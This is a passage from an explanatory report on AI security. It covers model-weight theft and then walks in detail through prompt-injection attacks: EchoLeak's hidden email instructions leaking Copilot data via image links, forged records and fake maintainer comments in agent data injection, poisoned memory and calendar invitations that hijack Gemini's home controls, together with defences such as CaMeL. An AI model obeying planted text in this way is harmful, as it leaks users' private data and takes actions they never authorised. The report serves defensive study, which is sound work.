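The levels don't include inspection or certification, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose about their own security. SL5 still appears to be some way off. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, a developer that doesn't improve its defences could become easier to attack.

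The large size of model weights helps defenders. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes. If a data centre's outgoing connection carried only one megabyte a second, a thief would need 39 hours to copy the model, which gives staff time to notice. Limiting the connection's speed doesn't help if copies exist elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though he expects them to confine the weights to data centres.

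Strict rules can slow down the researchers who build the models, because they need to work with the weights every day. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn the top security level into requirements for data centres, therefore includes researchers' productivity among its aims.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Google (2026) said in February that it had often stopped companies from trying this, but had not observed state-backed or similarly persistent hacking groups attacking frontier models directly. Developers have to look for unusual patterns of use, because the questions arrive through the same service that paying customers use and better protection for the stored weights won't stop them.

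The techniques that developers use to improve their models are even harder to protect, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these techniques, listing 44 methods of attack and setting out five security levels of its own. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a 140-gigabyte file, but it can't stop an employee from revealing a useful technique in a short conversation.

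## EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant leak its user's data

In early 2025, an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an email to one of its users. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that Aim knew of no setting that would have let a company's administrators prevent the attack.

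### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot retrieves only passages close in meaning to the user's question, so an email about one subject would normally be retrieved only for questions on that subject. To match more questions, Aim's researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office matters, such as taking leave, and repeated their hidden instructions in each one. They expected Copilot's search to split the email into separate passages, each of which could match a different question.

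Suppose an employee then asks Copilot about the leave policy. The search returns a section of the attacker's email along with some of the company's private documents, and Copilot adds them all to the context. In the email, the attacker instructs the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context, add it to the end of a web address, and present that address as the location of an image. When the answer appears on screen, the employee's browser tries to load the image, as it would on any web page. The request for the image carries the private information to the attacker's server, which logs it.

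The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including earlier chat messages and any files it had fetched. That request could not expose the rest of the mailbox.

Microsoft had four protections against attacks of this kind, and the email got past all of them. The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. The second was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The third was the browser's list of approved sites from which it could load images. One approved site belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address on request, so the data reached the attacker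 through Microsoft's own servers. Fourth, Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email included a request not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) takes its account of the attack from Aim. It lists three bypassed protections instead of four, leaving out the assistant's naming of its sources, which could have helped an employee notice the attack but wouldn't have stopped the data from leaking.

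The link filter and the list of approved sites failed because of ordinary oversights that Microsoft could correct, but the classifier is harder to fix. Ravia points out that training a good one takes many real examples, covering every subject, tone and language an attacker might use, and few such collections exist. Ordinary office email is also full of requests, so a classifier that blocked them all would be useless.

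### Severity and repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. During those four months or so, anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies made the flaw public on 11 June.

The vulnerability's public record, reproduced in GCVE (2025), contains two severity scores. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on an attack that is easy, requires no account and exposes confidential data. Microsoft's is higher because the company also judged that a flaw in one component could harm others and that the attacker might be able to alter some data.

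According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, in an entry dated three days after the disclosure.

### The boundary that databases have

Microsoft's repair closed the route that Aim had found. The underlying weakness is that nothing forces a language model to treat a stranger's email as information only. A parameterised query does force a database to treat a visitor's text that way, which is why it prevents SQL injection. In a staff directory that looks up whatever surname a visitor enters, such a query takes two lines:

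```
query = "SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?"
database.run(query, surname)
```

The first line contains the whole command, with a question mark in place of the surname. The second supplies the surname. By then the command is fixed, so the database can only compare the surname with the names in its table. If the visitor types a database command, the database searches for an employee with that text as a surname and finds no match.

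Copilot's model had no equivalent of the question mark. It received the employee's question, the private documents and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and any of the three could affect its answer.

### Role confusion

Developers do try to give models such a boundary. They put tags around each piece of text to show its role, such as user message or output from a tool like web search. They train the model to follow the user's text and to treat a tool's output as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates whether models rely on these tags.

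They built "role probes", simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a model as it processes each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token. To train the probes, they put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five kinds of tag. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would also appear. If the models relied on the tags, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output. In four models, the probes instead gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's own words, because the text sounded like a user's.

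This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to send a secret file to an outsider. They presented the same command in 212 ways, some of which stated that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as the user's text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most.

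A more elaborate version imitated the notes that some models write while working through a problem. Ordinary injections in a web page succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against the models tested, apart from one small model at 26%. Adding forged notes that justified the command raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. The style of the notes apparently mattered far more than their argument. In related tests on chatbots, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but reworded the notes in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

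The probes covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, because the researchers needed access to the models' internal calculations. The largest commercial models may distinguish roles better, although the forged notes also worked on chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Nobody has published a similar examination of the model behind Copilot, so it is only a guess that role confusion led it to follow requests that a stranger had addressed to the employee.

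### Why there may be no cure

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the parameterised query, because every method tried so far adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, as the EchoLeak email illustrates.

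David C concludes that developers should limit what a hijacked model can do, using ordinary code that the model can't override. One rule he recommends is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Copilot would lose access to the company's private files as soon as a stranger's email entered the context. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from using an internal document to answer a customer's email, which is much of the reason companies buy it. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a company can't accept the remaining risk.

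His argument is about current models, and he says only that there's a good chance no fix will be found. Ye and colleagues treat the problem as open. They think models could resist new attacks if their internal calculations kept roles properly separate, but they don't claim to know how to train such a model. Until someone does, it seems prudent to plan for some injections to succeed.

### False facts instead of commands

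Even a model that never followed instructions from a web page would still have to rely on some of the information there. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this through agent data injection, which plants a false fact that appears to come from a trusted source. The agent continues with the user's own task.

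Suppose an agent fetches today's email as a list of records. The mail service fills in each sender's name, which the agent can normally trust, and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the punctuation between records and then adds what looks like a second email, from the user's colleague Alice. The model then reads the attacker's one email as two.

Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. If *M* is the model's output, a planted command succeeds when

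*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

so that the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. A planted fact succeeds when

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

and the model responds as if the text were part of the trusted data. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would prevent the first result and do nothing about the second.

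SQL injection depends on exact punctuation, so a program can guard against it by escaping any quotation marks in a visitor's text, which marks them as ordinary characters. Models are less strict about punctuation, which makes them easier to fool. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forged records with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time. Replacing the quotation marks with dollar signs, which don't serve as quotation marks in the format, only reduced this to 38.8%.

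The researchers demonstrated the attack on commercial products. Browsing agents often number the items on a page and tell the model, for instance, that item 3 is the "Buy now" button. A product review can contain a fake entry that describes item 3 as a "Read more" button. Three agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, would click item 3 while trying to read the reviews, and so buy the product. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because it labelled items with random codes the attacker couldn't predict.

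Another attack used GitHub, where programmers discuss faults in shared software. A stranger posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment from one of the project's maintainers, recommending a command as a fix. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable when a user asked them to apply the maintainer's fix. They asked for approval before running the command, but their explanations repeated the false claim about who had suggested it. A user who trusted the explanation would probably have approved the command.

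In a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, planted facts succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 49.1% of 108 attempts, compared with 0.2% of 935 attempts for planted commands. The difference probably overstates how well the model resists commands. The researchers took the commands from an existing public test, whereas the planted facts were new, and Ye and colleagues argue that models often resist known attacks by recognising them. They cite work in which human testers who kept adapting their attacks routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect test scores. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for injections, flagged about a third of the commands but none of the facts. Of the defences Choi and colleagues tried, only the strictest stopped every planted fact, and it left the agent unable to finish most of its ordinary tasks.

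OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. An attacker must know the format in which an agent receives its data, but can often learn this by running the same agent on their own computer.

### Three conditions for theft

In a blog post with the same title as Aim's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison describes EchoLeak as a longer version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He writes that such theft is possible when a system has access to private data, processes text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

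Copilot met all three conditions, because it could search company files, it processed email from strangers, and its answers could make a browser contact another server. Removing any one would have prevented the theft. Without access to outside email, Copilot would never have received the instructions, and if its answers had appeared as plain text, without images or links, it would have had no automatic way to pass on what it found.

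Ravia proposes a new name, "LLM scope violation", for cases where an outsider's text leads the model to use private data without the user's consent. He hopes that a narrower category will lead to more specific defences. Willison thinks the problem is not new and needs no new name, since models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. His list of three conditions is more useful to someone choosing a product, who can check them without knowing how the model works. But the list covers only data theft. The fake "Read more" button could cost the user money without any private data leaving the system, so an agent that can buy things or run commands needs limits on those actions too.

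### SearchLeak and AgentCore

A year after EchoLeak became public, researchers at the data-security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot. Their attack, described in *SearchLeak* (2026), targeted Copilot Enterprise Search and required one click. The attacker put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and clicking the link sent them to Copilot as a prompt. Two ordinary web flaws then helped get the data out, one involving when the page displayed Copilot's answer and the other involving requests made by a server. The attacker could have taken emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes.

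The Next Web noted that tools that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop the link, because it led to microsoft.com. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it lower than EchoLeak, which it had given 9.3. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) lists scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, which had also given EchoLeak 7.5. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, but all three of Willison's conditions still held in Copilot a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and each new feature can add another way for malicious instructions to get in or data to get out.

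Some flaws in agent products have little to do with how models process text. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. AWS's August security bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), reports that someone with an account could put a tool request directly into a message, and AgentCore would carry it out, bypassing the model and any safeguards attached to it. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed conventionally, by having AgentCore check where a tool request came from before running it.

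Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a different problem in AgentCore's default permissions. An attacker who took over one agent could access the memories of other agents, run their code tools and extract sensitive data. After Unit 42 reported this, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default permissions were for development and testing. A default that gave each agent access only to its own memory would also protect people who don't read the warning.

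### Poisoned memory

EchoLeak worked only when the attacker's email and the private data were in the assistant's context at the same time. Shared access to memory can remove this limitation, because an agent can save notes during one task and read them during another.

Suppose an agent summarises a document from someone posing as a supplier, and the document says the supplier has a new bank account. The agent saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the application loads the note into the context. The note looks like the agent's own record, and nothing in it shows that a stranger supplied the account number. The agent follows the user's request and pays the wrong account. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss the note because it contains none.

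Deleting the email or document doesn't remove the note. The owner has to find the note and check every task that used it, which is only practical if the application records the source of each memory. If an attacker can write to other agents' memories as well as read them, one hijacked agent could plant the false account number in all of them.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

The only known EchoLeak attack was a demonstration that Aim's researchers built against a real product and reported privately, although Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. SearchLeak was also a demonstration, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation. Choi and colleagues likewise describe tests they carried out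 themselves. These cases are strong evidence that criminals could steal data through prompt injection, but they don't show that any criminal has done so.

The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image, and Copilot wouldn't have named the email responsible. Microsoft could have checked much more easily, since it stores Copilot's prompts and responses and could have searched them for suspicious addresses. Neither Ravia's account nor the public record describes what Microsoft or CISA examined.

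Severity scores can't fill the gap, since they measure how much damage an attack could do. Automated forecasts don't help in this case either. In November 2026, GCVE's page still showed an estimated 7% probability of exploitation for EchoLeak, 18 months after Microsoft had repaired the only service it affected.

Criminals may also have had easier options. The thief who took Drift's tokens in 2025 could export customer records from hundreds of companies without fooling a model. An attacker who tries prompt injection will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. David C therefore advises companies to log the model's inputs and outputs and every tool request, and to investigate failed requests.

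## CaMeL and other defences for agents that read untrusted text

EchoLeak worked because one model both read a stranger's email and decided what went into the answer. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes giving these two jobs to separate models. The paper's system, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), assumes that the model reading a stranger's text may be fooled and uses ordinary code to limit the consequences, instead of trying to make a model better at recognising injected commands.

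### One request through CaMeL

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The notes from that meeting, which other people may be able to edit, contain both Bob's email address and the document's name.

A model called the planner receives the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

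```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("last meeting with Bob")
filename = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(filename)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The two middle steps use `ask_reader` to call another model, the reader, which receives the notes and returns a piece of information such as an address. The reader has no tools. A conventional program called the interpreter runs the plan line by line, and only the interpreter can search files or send email.

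Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every file in the user's drive. The model that reads the notes may follow that instruction, but anything it writes only becomes the value of `filename` or `address`, so the plan still fetches one file and sends one email.

Willison had proposed this split two years earlier, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The CaMeL paper points out that an attacker can still get the reader to return the attacker's own address as Bob's. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

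To close the gap, CaMeL's interpreter gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so `address` is tagged as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. For `send_email`, the policy might allow any recipient on the user's list of trusted contacts and ask the user about anyone else, so an email to the attacker's address would not be sent without the user's approval.

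### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly and the planner writes a fixed plan, text in the notes can't add a step, choose a different tool, or get a value past a policy that forbids using it. Clever wording doesn't help the attacker, because the planner never receives the text and the policy checks only tags and values.

The reader can still return something false. An attacker could make it name a different document, which Bob would receive unless the policy also checked whether he was allowed to read it. If the user had asked only for a summary of the notes, the summary could contain whatever the attacker wanted the user to believe.

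The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies switched off, and none succeeded with them on. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is nervous about users having to think about security policies because he finds them hard himself.

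CaMeL's separation of the models doesn't help when the user asks the assistant to read a file and do what it says, because the file's author then decides the task. In the same test, the planner handled such a request by writing a loop that would carry out each instruction in the file, which let an attacker bypass the separation. CaMeL's developers had seen a similar case in their own tests, a payment made on instructions in a document, and they treat it as outside what the system is meant to prevent. It was one of only two injections recorded as successful in those tests. The other was a scoring error, in which the test counted the assistant's word-for-word quotation of some hotel reviews as an attack.

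CaMeL checks each policy at the moment of a tool call, which makes rules about a whole task awkward to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing, a rule that no single tool call breaks. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the complete plan before any tool runs. If some path through the plan would break a rule, it returns that path to the planner as a counterexample and requests a corrected plan. This keeps the agent from spending an hour on work that a policy will block at the last step.

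### What the protection costs

Most published tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti and others released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Researchers measure both how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

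In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran these tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-max model. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 21.2% of the time. With CaMeL, none succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. In a sample of 200 runs, the average time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds, mainly because CaMeL calls models repeatedly to write and revise its plans.

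Two other teams found the same pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of usefulness at about 20% and reports that CaMeL used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

All three teams were promoting defences of their own, so they had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original results more favourably, saying that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". The size of the performance loss depends on the model and the setup, but three separate teams found a large one, so a company considering CaMeL should expect it to fail at some tasks that an undefended agent could do.

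The perfect score also didn't carry over to other tests. When Li and colleagues used MCPTox, which hides the attack in the descriptions of the agent's tools, 12.3% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, compared with 38.1% on the undefended agent. These attacks probably got past CaMeL because its planner has to read those descriptions to write a plan. On AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads text across many records that the agent reads during a long job, 35.2% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL and 76.3% without it.

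Long tasks are hard for CaMeL even without an attacker, because the planner must prepare for things it hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Each branch covers something that might appear on the screen, such as an unexpected dialogue box.

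### Warnings, training and filters

Most other defences let a single model decide what the agent does and try to stop it from following instructions in untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, SecAlign trains the model to stick to the user's request, and PromptArmor uses a separate model to filter out suspicious passages.

Li and colleagues compared all three with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They also included a tool filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need.

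| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 15.5 |
| Spotlighting | 66.3 | 14.1 |
| SecAlign (training) | 48.1 | 1.5 |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 56.5 | 1.1 |
| Tool filter | 42.3 | 2.1 |
| CaMeL | 37.1 | 0.0 |

On these figures PromptArmor looks like the best trade-off, since it stops nearly every attack and reduces usefulness by three points. The tool filter reduces usefulness far more and still can't stop attacks that use only the tools the task requires. For example, an agent paying a bill needs its payment tool, and an attacker who only wants to change the recipient can do so with that tool alone.

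A serious weakness of the table is that its attacks came from a fixed list of six kinds, several of them published years ago, so a defence can do well by recognising familiar attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026) showed that such scores can get much worse when tasks are less predictable. Meta SecAlign, another version of the trained defence, allowed 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo but 9.0% on the less predictable tasks, and its completion rate under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%.

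### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can change their approach when something fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks using attacks that adapt in the same way. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack method they thought most likely to work against each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Under the adaptive attacks, the rates were above 90% for most of the 12.

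Defences of every type in the study failed. The attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95% against spotlighting, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of tests, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every test.

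These figures describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback from the defence. A criminal emailing strangers would have much less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an attacker with fewer resources, which didn't know which defence it faced and learned only whether each attempt had worked. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked every attack from the fixed list, but this attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defences that had come close to stopping the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective.

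CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Its guarantee would not depend on the attacker's wording, but an adaptive attacker could still look for a badly written policy or a value that no policy checks.

### A rule in words and a rule in code

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how well a company can protect its secrets by adding a sentence to an agent's instructions. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up access token, which its instructions allowed it to send to only one trusted server. The page contained text meant to make the agent send the token to a different server.

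GPT-4o never leaked the token when the page asked for it openly, but it did in 31.9% of trials when the researchers disguised the leak as a routine technical step. Removing the confidentiality rule raised the rate only to 38.1%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the rule had provided little protection.

A broader rule, which told the agent not to reveal the token "in any form", reduced leaks to zero in 120 trials. A version that listed specific forbidden actions but left out that phrase had a leak rate of 48.8%. An administrator could easily have preferred the second version because it was more detailed.

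Two measures in code stopped the leaks. One was an allow-list, which let the agent send data only to approved destinations. The other split the agent into a planner and a reader, as CaMeL does, but without CaMeL's tags and policies. With this split, Llama 3.1 8B leaked nothing in 80 trials of the disguised attacks, and in a separate check it produced good summaries of nine out of ten harmless pages.

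Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both results follow from the designs. The reader never had the token, so couldn't leak it, and the allow-list by definition blocked exactly what the test counted as a leak. The experiment is more useful as a warning about rules stated in words. It used older models and allowed the agent only one action per trial, and the pages didn't work on everything. The researchers also tried some of the pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. They couldn't tell which of its protections was responsible.

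An allow-list suits an agent that deals with a few known services, but it is less useful for an email assistant, which has to write to new people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that once email is a permitted channel, a hijacked agent can send stolen data in a plausible message. The choice of services on the list also matters, since EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service.

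### Asking a person

Human approval doesn't reliably solve this problem. It handles new recipients better than a list does, but in practice people stop checking what they approve. Li and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Willison worries about the same habit and points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

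The person also needs accurate information, which the coding agents in Choi and colleagues' tests did not provide. A better approval request would show facts taken directly from the interpreter, such as the recipient's full address and the file where the agent found it. It would also appear rarely enough that people would read it.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) is a guide to when an agent should need approval. It lists three abilities: processing untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent may have any two without supervision. If it needs all three in one session, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it covers purchases and deletions as well as data theft. It is easy to apply but rather coarse. For example, it would allow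 an agent to read strangers' messages and edit a public website unsupervised, and such an agent could do a good deal of harm without any private data.

### Why a low success rate can be unsafe

Newer models still obey some injected commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on 40 jobs such as debugging code and deploying software. Each model worked in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) where the researchers had planted instructions in files, program output and other material. They ran each combination of model, job and attack once. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when a model judged the results, or 15.4% when automatic checks did. The model judge's figures for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

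The team then tested defences on cases where attacks had worked especially often. With safety filters built for chatbots, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Adding instructions to the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but made some models less useful. The team didn't adapt the attacks to the new instructions, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that determined attackers could get around them.

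A rate of 3.2% may sound acceptable, but it describes a single attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 3.2%, an attacker needs about 20 attempts for a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the defender would have to keep *p* at about one in 10,000.

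Attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 1% might come from one attack that always works and 99 that never do, in which case repeating a failed email achieves nothing. But an attacker who tries something different each time may do better than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one disguised request, which succeeded 52% of the time on average. The formula gives 77% for two attempts and 89% for three, but they estimated 82% and 96%. Their estimates were higher because some versions worked every time, and an attacker who never reuses a version soon reaches one of those.

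An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If they send one email to 10,000 similar agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, about 100 will obey, even though each owner faced only one attempt.

If the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%. They were a fixed set, so the real uncertainty is greater. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that anyone can examine its interpreter and policies and work out what they allow.

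### Adding layers or removing powers

Imperfect defences are still worth having if they don't slow the agent or reduce the number of tasks it completes too much. With Qwen3-max, PromptArmor lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 63.2% and made the agent take about one and a half times as long. If a filter stops 90% of attacks and the model resists 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. Blocking an attempt can also help the owner notice the attacker, if someone reads the logs. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in breaking filters but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

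That 1% assumes that the layers fail independently, but an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past all of them together. Nasr and colleagues found such text even against several filters combined. More filters also mean more false alarms. Willison argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is a failure in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

The alternative, which David C also recommends, is to limit what a fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft, recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025). The drawback is that the ability to take on arbitrary tasks is much of what companies want from an agent.

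Newer designs may reduce these drawbacks. In Li and colleagues' own system, ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions lists the actions the request authorises, including details such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Ordinary code then checks every action against the list. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to add it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack, completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks and took 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent, according to its developers. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded. Attackers could sometimes make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model approved it.

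For actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as payments and deletions, limits in code are safer, even when they make the agent less capable. Filters and training make more sense as additions to those limits, or for work where a mistake does little damage. For example, an agent that only drafts replies for its user to read can tolerate a rate of successful attacks that would be too dangerous in one that sends them.

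Security also depends on how users phrase their requests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user didn't name an action and left the agent to do whatever the text called for. If the user asks the agent to "pay the plumber £200", a policy can check the payment against that amount and recipient, but a request to "deal with my inbox" lets anyone who has written to the user influence what the agent does.

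## Calendar invitations, road signs and robots: hijacks with physical effects

Someone who knows a person's email address can often add an event to that person's calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open a flat's windows, start its boiler and turn on its lights. On an Android phone, the same method made the assistant join a Zoom call and stream video of the user.

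The attack is an indirect prompt injection, like EchoLeak. The attacker puts instructions in the title of the event, and when the user asks Gemini what is coming up this week, it fetches the title along with the rest of the calendar.

Google had partly prepared for this. In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and home devices. The calendar agent can't start the home agent, and each agent keeps its context private. But an agent's output goes back to the orchestrator, and here that output included the title the attacker had written. In it, the attacker instructed the assistant to wait until the user typed a common reply such as "thanks" before using the home agent. By then the orchestrator was handling a new message from the user, so it could start the home agent itself.

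The attacker needs only a laptop and the victim's email address, but the attack works under limited conditions. The victim's calendar must accept invitations from that sender, which depends on a setting that Nassi and colleagues think most people leave at its default. The victim must also have connected the windows or boiler to Google's home system, and the attacker presumably has to guess which devices are connected. The victim then has to ask about the calendar and reply with one of the words the attacker chose.

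The researchers filmed their demonstrations but reported no success rate. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack isn't guaranteed to activate, because the assistant must first retrieve the poisoned event.

### How the researchers rated the danger

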